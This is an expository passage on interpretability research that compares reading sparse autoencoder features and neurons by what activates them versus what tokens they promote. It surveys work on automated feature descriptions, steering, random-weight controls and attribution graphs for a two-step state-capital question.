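Bricken and colleagues named the four kinds of text that activate the citation-and-Korean neuron but reported nothing about the tokens it promotes, so the example doesn't rule out a shared output effect. Shone and Dunlap list the paper among the sources of the view that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, and then re-examine that view by looking at outputs.

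The missing ablation test would be simple to run in a one-layer model. It might show that the neuron helps predict an output shared by all four kinds of text, such as a punctuation mark, or that it helps predict different outputs in different kinds of text, such as author names in citations and Korean characters in Korean text.

The paper does describe the outputs of two other neurons. One fires on a range of non-English languages, and the tokens it promotes include Russian and Korean ones. The single description "promotes foreign text in foreign text" fits both its inputs and its outputs fairly well. But the neuron also makes Korean more likely in the middle of a Russian sentence, much as the toy neuron made *yoghurt* more likely after *traffic*. Bricken and colleagues think it makes sense to use one neuron for several languages, because a text in one language seldom switches to another,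 so the model can use the context to determine which language applies.

The second neuron fires on base64 strings, code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. (Base64 is a way of writing any data, such as an email attachment, using only letters, digits and a couple of symbols.) The neuron promotes base64 tokens slightly and filename endings much more. A filename could easily come next in code, HTML or a web address, so these contexts may partly share an output, but this doesn't explain the base64 strings.

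Theory also suggests that some neurons are real mixtures. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. The model sees four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each always followed by a different next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct token, so lower is better.

If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time:

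loss = ¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If it fires on both A and B, the model always has to choose between two tokens:

loss = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

So training favors the mixed neuron. Whenever it fires, it promotes one right token and one wrong one. This isn't superposition, because at most one context is present and the only neuron is either on or off, so nothing overlaps. The researchers had met the same problem in practice when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. They hoped each neuron would have a single meaning, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

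### The case for output directions

The features are much easier to interpret than the neurons. People usually interpret a feature as detecting something in the text, and its effect on the output as following from what it detects. A commenter on the paper argued online that in this particular model it makes more sense to start from the feature's effect on the output.

The argument rests on how far the feed-forward layer is from either end of the model. Between the text and the layer's activations are the attention layer and the ReLU function, both of which are nonlinear. Between the activations and the logits there is little more than two matrix multiplications. Ignoring a rescaling step, a feature of strength *s* changes the logits by

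*s* × (*U* × *W* × *d*)

where *d* is the feature's direction in the space of the 512 activations, *W* contains the neurons' write vectors and *U* is the unembedding matrix. Each feature therefore corresponds to one fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the vocabulary. When the SAE breaks the activations into a few features, it also breaks the layer's effect on the prediction into a few such patterns. On this view, a feature is a change to the logits that the layer makes rarely but strongly, and its activating contexts are simply the places where that change is useful.

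Bricken and colleagues had already accepted part of this, writing that every feature in a one-layer model can be interpreted as an "action feature" as well as an "input feature". The disagreement is about which interpretation is more basic.

The commenter's argument has a gap, which the commenter partly acknowledged. The matrix *W* turns 512 activations into 128 numbers, so at least 384 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the output, but the SAE must reconstruct those dimensions too. Suppose two neurons have identical write vectors, and one feature is the direction (1, 0) while another is (0, 1). Both features change the logits in the same way, and only their activating contexts distinguish them. A feature therefore determines an output direction, but several features can share the same one.

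The SAE also computes how strongly a feature is active using weights separate from the feature's direction. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose replication appears alongside the paper, compared the two in another one-layer model and found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5. So the vector that activates a feature is related to the vector the feature adds, but not identical to it.

### Base64 strings and the word *the*

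One feature is active in base64 strings and promotes tokens such as *zf*, *mF* and *Gp*. It can be described as a detector that responds to base64 by making the tokens likely to come next more probable, or as an output direction that promotes those tokens and is active in base64 because they are rarely likely anywhere else. Neither description is simpler. Base64 tokens follow base64 tokens, so the situation the feature detects and the action it triggers are nearly the same.

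The difference is clearer across all three base64 features in the dictionary. The one just described fires mostly on letters, and a second fires mostly on single digits. Comparing their outputs explains why the model needs a separate feature for digits. Both features promote largely the same tokens, but the digit feature promotes further digits much less. This is because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so another digit token won't follow a single digit.

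At first, the third base64 feature had no obvious rule for when it fired. Bricken and colleagues found the pattern by examining its inputs. It responded strongly to *ICAgICAg*, which encodes six spaces, and the strings in its top examples decode to ordinary readable text. The tokens it promotes are plausible base64, like those of the other two features, so a quick look at the output would not have revealed the pattern.

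The features for *the* are the commenter's best evidence. In one of the larger dictionaries, more than a hundred features respond mainly to this word, each in a different kind of text. Claude described one feature in the 4,096-feature dictionary as firing on *the*, especially in writing about materials science. The feature promotes *magnetic*, *coupling*, *electron* and *scattering*, which is less strange for a small network than detecting *the* in materials science. These words often follow *the* in materials science papers, so the feature is usually active there.

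Bricken and colleagues also look at the output when they discuss why the model might need such features. Suppose the model had one feature for *the*, which added 2 to the logit of every noun, and another for physics, which added 2 to the logit of every physics term. The logit of *electron* would correctly rise by 4 after *the* in a physics paper. But it would also rise by 2 after *the* in a recipe, or in a physics paper where the next word has to be a verb. A feature for "*the* in physics" can add 4 only after *the* in a physics text.

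Bricken and colleagues also consider another possible explanation, that the SAE may create the combination even if the model represents *the* and physics separately, because training penalises one combined feature less than two separate ones. They think the model itself combines them to some extent, but they did not determine how much is due to the SAE. They found that the features become more specialised as the dictionary grows. The smallest dictionary has a feature for *the* in mathematical writing that promotes words like *denominator* and *remainder*. Larger dictionaries have separate features, including one for machine learning that promotes *dataset* and *classifier* and one for abstract algebra that promotes *quotient* and *subgroup*.

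### Cases where the readings disagree

The two readings lead to different predictions about a feature's rarer contexts. If the materials-science feature detects the word *the*, it should not fire on other words. If its role is to promote *magnetic* and *scattering*, it should also fire on other words that those terms can follow. The commenter noticed that it seems to fire sometimes on *each* and *with* in similar papers. The feature for *the* in mathematics also fires on *this* and on adjectives such as *special*, which can precede the same nouns.

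A feature for DNA sequences is a cleaner example. It fires on long strings of the letters A, C, G and T, and promotes more of them. It also fires on the last characters of "5'-", a label that scientists conventionally write before a DNA sequence. Switching the feature off there made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed. Firing on the label fits a unit that promotes DNA letters better than one that detects them.

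The detector reading still works if we say the feature detects "DNA is about to appear", but then it no longer differs from the output reading, because the input property is just the predicted output.

Other features are evidence against interpreting features as output directions. One fires mainly on *pone*, an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations such as "pone.0082392", and its one strong effect is to promote the full stop. Almost every English sentence ends in a full stop, so a feature that served to promote it should fire often, but this one is active on only 0.02% of tokens. "Promotes a full stop" is true but useless for predicting when the feature fires, and "detects *pone*" predicts this much better.

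These examples suggest a rough rule. The output description is enough to identify a unit when the tokens it promotes are likely in only one kind of context, as with DNA. When the promoted token is common, many units promote it in different situations, and only their input descriptions can distinguish them.

To see whether features recur, Bricken and colleagues also looked in a second model, trained on the same data from a different random starting point, for features that fired in the same places. The comparison also bears on whether a feature's input side or output side is more basic. For the Arabic feature, the activations in the two models correlated at 0.91, but the effects on the logits correlated at only 0.23. For the *pone* feature, the activations correlated at 0.98, but the effects on the logits were negatively correlated.

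The matched features in the two models share a set of contexts and a strong effect on a few important tokens. Both *pone* features raise the logit of the full stop, and both Arabic features raise the logits of Arabic characters. The many small effects on other tokens, which Bricken and colleagues attribute to interference, differ between the models, probably because other parts of the model have already made those tokens unlikely. When the researchers counted only the effect on the token that actually came next, the matched features agreed much better. If a feature were essentially a direction in logit space, one would expect the small effects to recur as well.

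### Features in deeper networks

The argument for output directions holds only if nothing nonlinear follows the feed-forward layer. In a deep network, this is true only of the last feed-forward layer. A feature in the middle of a 40-layer model has many nonlinear steps before and after it, so the tokens it promotes may not reveal its function, as with the GPT-2 neuron that acts through an attention head.

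Yet researchers have found similar-looking features in the middle layers of deep models, which the commenter took as a sign that the one-layer results were not peculiar to that model. Those features are far from the logits, so closeness to the logits can't explain why their contexts are readable. The output reading can be extended to them by describing each feature by what later layers do in response to it. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. A description based on later layers is harder to check than a list of tokens, because a single feature may affect several later components in different ways.

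### Readable features in random networks

Both readings assume that a feature with a clear description reflects something the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of each model, and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, which left them unable to predict text.

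For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 features and had a language model write a description of each one from its activating examples. The language model was then given passages with certain tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether the marks showed where the feature was active. A score of 0.5 means its judgments were no better than guessing, and 1 means they were perfect. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. They differed more in the smallest models.

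Still, not every description passes. In another version of the experiment, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's usual vector with fresh random noise, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. The trained model's features then scored close to 0.5.

That control suggests that the readable features in random networks come from the fixed vectors that represent words in the input. In an ordinary transformer, the word *span* always enters the network as the same vector. Random weights turn this vector into another pattern fairly consistently, so an SAE can assign a feature to it. The description "fires on the word *span*" is then accurate and can easily score highly, even though the network has computed nothing of interest. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks were active on only one or a few different tokens. Features responded to a wider range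 of tokens in later layers of the trained models, but not in those of the random ones.

They conclude only that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs find something real in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing real. Ye and colleagues found that neurons were barely easier to describe in a trained network than in a random one, which supports the same conclusion.

Bricken and colleagues had already run a similar control in 2023, training an SAE on a copy of their one-layer model with shuffled weights. According to Heap and colleagues, the automated scores distinguished the trained model from the shuffled one. But the 2023 paper's appendix reports that when Claude predicted where features would fire, the median score was higher for the shuffled model. That model had more features that fired on a single word, and these were the easiest to describe. For the remaining features,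 the trained model scored higher.

The results were much clearer on the output side. Claude's descriptions predicted the promoted tokens with 74% accuracy in the trained model and 50%, which is chance level, in the shuffled one. The human ratings, which also covered the promoted tokens, favoured the trained model too. The evidence for the Arabic and DNA features is therefore much stronger than a readable list of contexts alone would provide, because their effects on the output also make sense.

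Still, shuffling the output weights makes a feature's effects meaningless, so the shuffled model was certain to fail this test. A harder control would keep the read weights random and train only the write vectors. The layers that Garcia and colleagues constructed also stored facts using random read weights. In such a network, a feature for *span* might well promote sensible continuations of *span*, even though training had not shaped when it fires.

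## Measuring whether a description of inputs predicts effects on output

OpenAI researchers introduced the practice of having a language model describe another network's neurons five months before Bricken and colleagues' work. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. The method tests a description only against the inputs, and this limitation remained when researchers soon applied it to SAE features.

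### Scoring a description by simulation

GPT-4 first read passages in which a neuron fired strongly, with the activation noted beside each token, and wrote a short description. It then received only that description and some text, and guessed the neuron's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. For instance, if the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and GPT-4 guesses 0, 0, 10 and 0, the score is 0.97.

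Most descriptions scored badly. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Descriptions written by people scored better than GPT-4's. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the explainer and the network are both long outdated. The method has since become much cheaper. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI put the cost of describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. In some later audits, AI agents write the descriptions.

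The score doesn't measure what the neuron does to the output. If someone replaced a neuron's write vector with random numbers, its activations on a given text would stay the same, because they depend only on what earlier layers have written. The score of its description would therefore stay the same too. Bills and colleagues also tried "ablation scoring", in which they put the guessed activations into the network in place of the real ones and compared the outputs. This tests whether the guesses are accurate where the neuron affects the output, but the real write vector is still in place, so the description doesn't need to mention the output.

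OpenAI acknowledged the problem with the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might make a capital letter more likely in the next word, or it might help the model count sentences, and the description "fires on full stops" fits both equally well.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same GPT-4 descriptions more strictly. It checked whether a neuron fires on all and only the texts that refer to the described concept, and whether the neuron plays a causal role in how the model handles that concept. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates on the first test and "little to no causal efficacy" on the second. Since many of the descriptions were wrong about the inputs, these results can't show whether a correct input description would have predicted the output.

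### Separate tests for inputs and outputs

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested the two sides separately. They had GPT-4o mini write descriptions from three kinds of evidence:

- **MaxAct** is the usual method, based on the passages that activate the unit most.
- **VocabProj** applies the logit lens to the unit's output direction and uses the 50 tokens at each end of the resulting list.
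- **TokenChange** holds the unit at a high activation while the model reads 32 random snippets, and uses the tokens whose logits change most on average. Unlike VocabProj, it includes effects that pass through later layers.

They applied these methods to 9,600 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 Small, and to 2,560 neurons from the chat version of Llama-3.1 8B.

For the input test, another language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the unit's peak activation in each sentence was higher, on average, for the first five. For the output test, the researchers forced the unit's activation to various strengths while the model continued prompts such as "I think". They did the same with two random units, and a judge model picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description,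 with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed in three of the SAE groups, with margins of error of up to three points. For one of the last two rows, GPT-4o mini wrote a single description from all the evidence, and for the other, the researchers joined the three separate descriptions.

| Evidence used | Llama-3.1 8B, feed-forward: input | output | GPT-2, residual stream: input | output | GPT-2, feed-forward: input | output |
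|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.4 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 | 39.7 | 34.0 |
| VocabProj | 20.2 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 42.8 | 6.3 | 38.3 |
| TokenChange | 25.4 | 53.1 | 25.4 | 43.4 | 6.1 | 36.5 |
| All evidence together | 62.7 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 37.1 |
| Three descriptions joined | 39.1 | 55.5 | 42.4 | 46.9 | 24.4 | 37.2 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that activating passages (MaxAct) give better descriptions of inputs, while VocabProj and TokenChange give better descriptions of outputs. MaxAct's advantage on inputs is clear in every column. The other two methods do better on outputs in Gemma-2's residual stream, where MaxAct passed the output test 49.2% of the time, VocabProj 56.5% and TokenChange 54.9%. But the output differences are small in the groups shown here, and MaxAct is slightly ahead in GPT-2's residual stream. The test is also noisy, as the researchers acknowledge.

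For the Llama neurons, MaxAct passed the input test 85.6% of the time and VocabProj 71.2%. The output-based methods again did better on the output test. The neurons' high input scores don't mean they are easier to describe than SAE features. An SAE feature is exactly zero on most text, so a useless description usually produces a tie at zero, which counts as a failure. A Llama neuron's activation is almost always nonzero, so a useless description should pass about half the time.

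Combining the evidence improved both input and output scores. In Gemma-2, the combinations beat the best single method by 6–10%. More surprisingly, adding logit-lens tokens to the activating passages raised the *input* score in GPT-2's residual stream from 44.4% to 59.6%. This could mean that the tokens a feature promotes are a clue to what activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues favour a more mundane explanation, that a longer description gives the sentence writer more chances to include at least one token that activates the feature.

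The researchers read and compared the MaxAct (input) and VocabProj (output) descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. In 41% of cases the two were similar. In 23% the output description was a more general version of the input description, and in another 23% the two covered different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. So an accurate input description often gives a fair idea of the output, at least when both sides can be described. These percentages exclude features with an inaccurate description on either side, which may include the most mixed ones.

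### Finding inputs for dead features

Output descriptions also helped with features that seemed to have no inputs. Researchers call an SAE feature "dead" if it never activates on the text they search, and up to 29% of features in some Gemma-2 SAEs were dead. MaxAct can't describe these features because it relies on passages that activate them.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the tokens that each of 1,850 dead features would promote to guess what might activate it. For each feature, they tried 150 sentences written by a language model and 1,450 short sequences of the promoted or suppressed tokens. These inputs activated 62% of the dead features in residual-stream SAEs, but only 9.1% of those in feed-forward SAEs. In nearly three quarters of the successes, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough.

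The difference between 62% and 9.1% probably reflects what the two kinds of SAE reconstruct. A residual-stream feature reads from and writes to the same vector, and the direction it detects tends to be close to the one it writes. Putting a matching token into the text adds something close to that direction to the stream, which can activate the feature directly. A feed-forward SAE reconstructs the layer's output, and a token in the text may not lead the layer to output the matching direction. The successes should also be compared with a baseline, since 1,600 attempts with random tokens might activate some of these features too. Even if a feature fires on one isolated token at the start of a text, it may have no role in ordinary text.

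### A feature that fires on business news and promotes *war*

In an example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, two correct descriptions of the same feature differ. The feature is active mainly in sentences about business and financial competition, but it promotes words about war rather than the words about money or companies that its inputs would suggest. The two descriptions fit together in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", so the feature's contexts do share an output effect, but it is hard to guess from the topic.

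Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, propose two scores that can put numbers on such cases. Both start from the 20 tokens that rank highest when the logit lens is applied to the feature's output direction. The input score compares this list with the tokens that activate the feature:

input score = (passages whose most active token is on the list) / (all passages)

They used between 20 and 100 strongly activating passages per feature. Suppose the war feature has 20 passages, and it is most active on *trade* in nine, *bidding* in six, *price* in three and *war* in two. If the list includes *war* but none of the other three words, the input score is 2/20 = 0.1.

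For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and find the listed token that now ranks highest in the prediction. If *r* is its rank, *p* its probability and |*V*| the size of the vocabulary, then

*P* = (1 − *r* / |*V*|) × *p*

output score = *P* with the feature amplified − *P* without it

If amplification raises the probability of *war* from almost zero to 0.6, making it the top prediction, the output score is about 0.6. Gemma-2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets hardly matters unless the token ranks very low. In practice, the score is close to the highest probability among the listed tokens.

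Arad and colleagues computed the scores for 100 random features per layer in the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma-2, all from residual-stream SAEs. In the first half of the layers, input scores were typically high and output scores near zero. In the last third it was the other way round, and in between both were low. Few features scored high on both. The researchers therefore distinguish "input features" from "output features", with a small number of hybrids. Three of their examples show what the scores pick up:

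| Layer | Top logit-lens token | Input score | Output score | Text under strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | *primary* | 0.82 | 0.000005 | repeats *school* |
| 18 | *contact* | 0.87 | 0.22 | repeats *lenses* |
| 22 | *hair* | 0 | 0.81 | repeats *hair* |

### Why one feature seldom scores high on both

A feature gets high input and output scores only if it fires on certain tokens and then promotes tokens from the same list, so these results don't show that a feature's inputs usually tell us little about its outputs. Words rarely follow themselves, so a feature that fires on *hair* and promotes *hair* as the next word would seldom be useful. A feature that fires just before *hair* is more useful, but it gets an input score of zero even if *hair* is the expected next word in every context where it fires. The toy neuron that promoted *jam* after *traffic* and *strawberry* would also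 get an input score of zero.

The *primary* feature shows the opposite problem. Its output score is almost zero, yet strong steering made the model write *school* over and over, as though the previous word had been *primary*. The feature's input description therefore predicts its effect on the output quite well. The score doesn't reflect this effect because *school* is not among the tokens that the logit lens lists. The *contact* feature counts as a hybrid because *lenses* is on its list.

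The logit lens shows *primary* for a feature that promotes *school* because Gemma-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into logits at the end. A direction that means "the current word is *primary*" therefore shows up in the logit lens as a prediction of *primary*. Llama-3.1 8B uses two different matrices, and Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared how many features in each model had a logit-lens list made up of closely related tokens. In Gemma-2, the share was high in early and late layers and lower in the middle. In Llama, it was close to zero in the early layers and rose to over 50% at the end.

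Many of Llama's early features still matched a coherent group of tokens when Liu and Deng compared the weights that *activate* each feature with the matrix that turns tokens into vectors. The share of such features fell with depth. Arad and colleagues' input score would probably miss them, because it uses a feature's output direction even to measure its response to inputs. Both models show the general shift from detecting tokens to predicting them, but the high input scores in Gemma-2's early layers depend partly on its shared matrix.

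Features in the middle layers may score low because they act through attention in the next layer. Liu and Deng measured how strongly each feature's direction could affect that attention, and in both architectures the effect was largest around the middle layers. They then removed features that they had identified from the weights as directing attention. Removing those predicted to determine where a token attends changed that attention at least 43 times as much, at the median, as removing comparison features that wrote vectors of similar length at the same position. These features resemble the GPT-2 neuron that acts through an attention head.

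### Choosing features to steer with

The output score is useful for steering a model, despite what it leaves out. Arad and colleagues steered with each feature across 50 neutral openings and counted how many of the listed tokens appeared in each 20-token continuation. The average count was 0.5–0.6 without selection and 1.1–1.4 among features with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Selecting by output score also raised the average within the later layers alone, where it started at about 0.8, so the score does more than pick out late layers.

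This first test is somewhat circular, because it selects features that promote the listed tokens after one prompt and then counts the same tokens after other prompts. AxBench, a public benchmark for steering, is a more independent check. It pairs each feature with a concept, and a judge model rates the steered text for fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept. The overall score runs from 0 to 2. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average overall score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31.

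Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but they measure it against AxBench's original SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Their own unfiltered runs scored much higher, and compared with those runs, selection improved the score by a factor of 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in the other. The filtered averages also exclude every concept whose feature failed the selection, while the averages for rival methods include those concepts. Prompting the model to write about the concept scored about 1.07 in AxBench's tests, well above any SAE result. Still, the gain from selection shows that a feature associated with a concept may do little to make the model write about it.

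### One feature, removed in many contexts

A feature's effect may also vary between contexts, so that no single output description is right. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this in the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, using three types of SAE. They removed the same feature in many contexts where it was active and recorded the change in every token's logit. One of their measures of consistency is

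the average cosine between the logit changes, over all pairs of contexts

Few features came close to an average of 1. The SAE always removes a multiple of the same vector, so the variation arises in the later layers.

Features involved in recalling which country a city is in had somewhat more regular effects, though these usually spread over several directions. The effects were most scattered for features that were active throughout tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Yet these copying-type features clearly mattered in a task where the prompt assigned arbitrary labels to groups of words and the model had to output the right one. Removing nine of them together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine comparable features left it at 93.6% on average.

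Such features may still have consistent output effects, if an "output effect" can be an operation. A feature that helps the model repeat whatever followed the same text earlier in the prompt will promote *enlarged* in one prompt and another word in the next. "Helps copy the earlier word" would describe its output in every context, although no list of promoted tokens could. Hoang and colleagues' results fit this interpretation, but scattered effects alone don't establish it, because a feature with several unrelated functions would produce them too.

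The cosine can also make a consistent effect look inconsistent. Suppose removing a feature lowers the logit of *Paris* by 2 in each of two contexts, and also shifts 200,000 other logits by 0.01 each, in patterns that are unrelated between the two contexts. The small shifts contribute 200,000 × 0.01² = 20 to the squared length of each change, and *Paris* contributes 4. The cosine is then about 4/24, or 0.17, even though the one effect that matters is the same in both contexts. Small effects distorted Bricken and colleagues' comparison of features across two models in the same way.

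### Could the dictionary cause the gap?

Most of this evidence concerns SAE features. Arad and colleagues, Liu and Deng, and Hoang and colleagues tested no neurons. The GPT-4 descriptions covered only neurons, and only Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the same tests on both neurons and SAE features. An SAE has separate detecting and writing weights, so training could in principle pair a detector with an output direction that is barely related to it. The resulting mismatch between what activates the feature and how it affects the output would then come from the SAE rather than the model.

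This can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama neurons showed the same split between input and output descriptions, and no dictionary was involved. Moreover, Liu and Deng found that the detecting and writing weights in Gemma-2's SAEs were closely aligned. They also found that the number of features specialised for attention rises and falls every two layers, matching Gemma-2's alternation between layers that attend to nearby tokens and layers that attend to the whole text. Llama's layers don't alternate in this way, and the pattern is absent there.

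But some findings depend on the dictionary. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compares how often features are active with whether they have a causal effect, across 20 SAEs. In three SAE designs, rarely active features were more likely to have an effect (correlations between −0.70 and −0.10). In the fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, frequently active ones were more likely to have an effect (+0.74). Hoang and colleagues also cite work in which SAEs with partly random, untrained weights did about as well at causal editing as fully trained ones. A successful intervention on an SAE feature therefore shows that its direction affects the output, but not that the direction is a unit in the model's own computation.

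## Groups of neurons in a two-step question about state capitals

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model needs the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. If it works out the answer in two steps, one part of the network has to output "Texas" and another part has to use that as input. This makes it harder to separate what a neuron responds to from what it does.

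### Features for Texas and features for saying *Austin*

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied this prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for the model's feed-forward layers, and examined these features instead of the neurons. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input, so it imitates the computation and not just the result. "Cross-layer" means that each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to all later layers.

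They then drew an attribution graph, in which arrows show how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and grouped related features by hand. In the simplified graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word *capital* activate what Lindsey and colleagues call "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capital cities. The Texas and "say a capital" features promote *Austin* both directly and by activating "say Austin" features. Another path leads from Dallas to *Austin* without passing through Texas.

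These labels include both topics, such as "Texas", and effects on the output, such as "say Austin". A "say X" feature typically fires just before the model outputs X, but a feature can't be identified as "say X" from when it fires alone. Lindsey and colleagues also found a feature that fires where *Austin* is the likely next token and makes it less likely, much like the GPT-2 neurons that suppress years.

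The graph describes the transcoder, so the researchers tested the groups in Haiku itself by forcing each group's activation to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", while suppressing the *capital* features weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected the Texas features. The final answers changed as the labels suggest. The model named other state capitals when the Dallas features were suppressed, and things that weren't capitals when "say a capital" was suppressed.

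In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same prompt with *Oakland* in place of *Dallas* and identified the features for California. When they then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered *Sacramento*. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce that answer. Swapping in places other than US states sometimes required activating the new features more strongly.

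Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so the results could have contradicted those choices. But they report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Later work suggests that the success with two-step recall was not isolated. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo ran 45,596 swaps on Gemma-2-2B, and their labelled groups steered the model as predicted in all four factual domains they tested. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes an automatic grouping method that found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals.

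### Scoring every neuron at once

Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in plain neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 of them, so ablating each one separately would take a very long time. They used a method called RelP, which scores them all together:

1. Choose a number to explain, such as the sum of the five highest logits.
2. Run the model normally and store every activation.
3. Treat the nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers. The attention pattern, the divisor in the rescaling step and the ratio of Swish's output to its input all keep the values they had on this prompt.
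4. Work backwards through this simplified network to find how much the chosen number would change per unit of each neuron's activation.
5. Multiply that rate by the neuron's activation.

Gated neurons need a correction because they multiply two readings of the same stream. Suppose the gate reading is 2 and the other reading is 3. Swish turns 2 into 1.76, a ratio of 0.88, so the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28. The gate reading gets a score of 2 × (0.88 × 3) = 5.28, and the other reading gets 3 × (0.88 × 2) = 5.28. These scores add up to twice the activation, so RelP halves the rates when it passes backwards through such a product. With this rule, the scores have the same total at every layer, and each can be read as a share of the final logits.

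Because the attention pattern is frozen, the attribution does not count a neuron's effect on where later heads attend. It would miss this effect in a neuron like the one in layer 4 of GPT-2 Medium.

To compare neurons with SAE features, Arora and colleagues used sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb has to agree with *secretaries*. They kept the highest-scoring units, set all the others to their average activations, and calculated

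faithfulness = (*L*(kept units) − *L*(no units)) / (*L*(full model) − *L*(no units))

where *L* is the lead of the correct verb form over the incorrect one, in logits. If the lead is 5 in the full model, 0 with every unit averaged and 4.5 with the kept units, faithfulness is 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, averaging only the selected units to see whether the lead disappeared.

About 200 neurons gave a nearly perfect result on both tests, roughly as few units as the SAE needed. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, mainly because those comparisons used the coordinates of the layer's output instead of its hidden units. Switching to hidden units made the circuits about 100 times smaller. RelP closed most of the remaining gap between neurons and the SAE. It replaced a method that raises activations in small steps, as in the search for knowledge neurons, and needed one backward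 pass instead of ten.

The 200 neurons carry the difference between singular and plural, not all of English grammar. The other neurons kept their average activations over similar sentences, so they still supplied whatever those sentences have in common, including the prediction that a verb comes next. A small circuit also doesn't show that each of its neurons has only one function, since any of them may do something unrelated in other texts.

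### Twenty-three neurons in six groups

For the capitals task, Arora and colleagues put 50 questions to the chat version of Llama, including "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had high scores. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups that matched those in Haiku:

| Group | Neurons | Layers (0 to 31) |
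|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 |
| state | 6 | 0 to 21 |
| capital | 6 | 3 to 20 |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 |
| say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 |
| say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 |

The researchers multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the top answer in the direction the group's label suggests for every group except "state". Suppressing the two Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. However, the researchers report only one selected factor per group, and a factor of −4 reverses and quadruples the activations, whereas removing a group would set them to zero. The 23 neurons are less than a tenth of the 257, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions fitted the task.

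In *ADAG*, the same team (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later automated the grouping and used a milder test, setting whole groups to zero. For each neuron, ADAG calculates two profiles: how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each leading answer. It groups two neurons only if both profiles match. The second condition matters because neurons with similar inputs often have opposite effects on the answer. The two neurons pushed every candidate answer in opposite directions in 10–23% of the pairs grouped by standard clustering methods, compared with 0.1% or less of those grouped by ADAG.

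The model normally gives *Austin* a probability of 96.5%. When the researchers set a group labelled "capital city first token" to zero, *Texas* became the top answer at 93.4%, so the model completed the first step and output the intermediate result. Removing the "Dallas Texas" group had a weaker effect, lowering *Austin* to 52.7% and raising *Oklahoma* to 22.1%. Information about Texas must therefore also reach the answer by other routes, such as the shortcut or neurons outside the group. Removing most other groups changed little.

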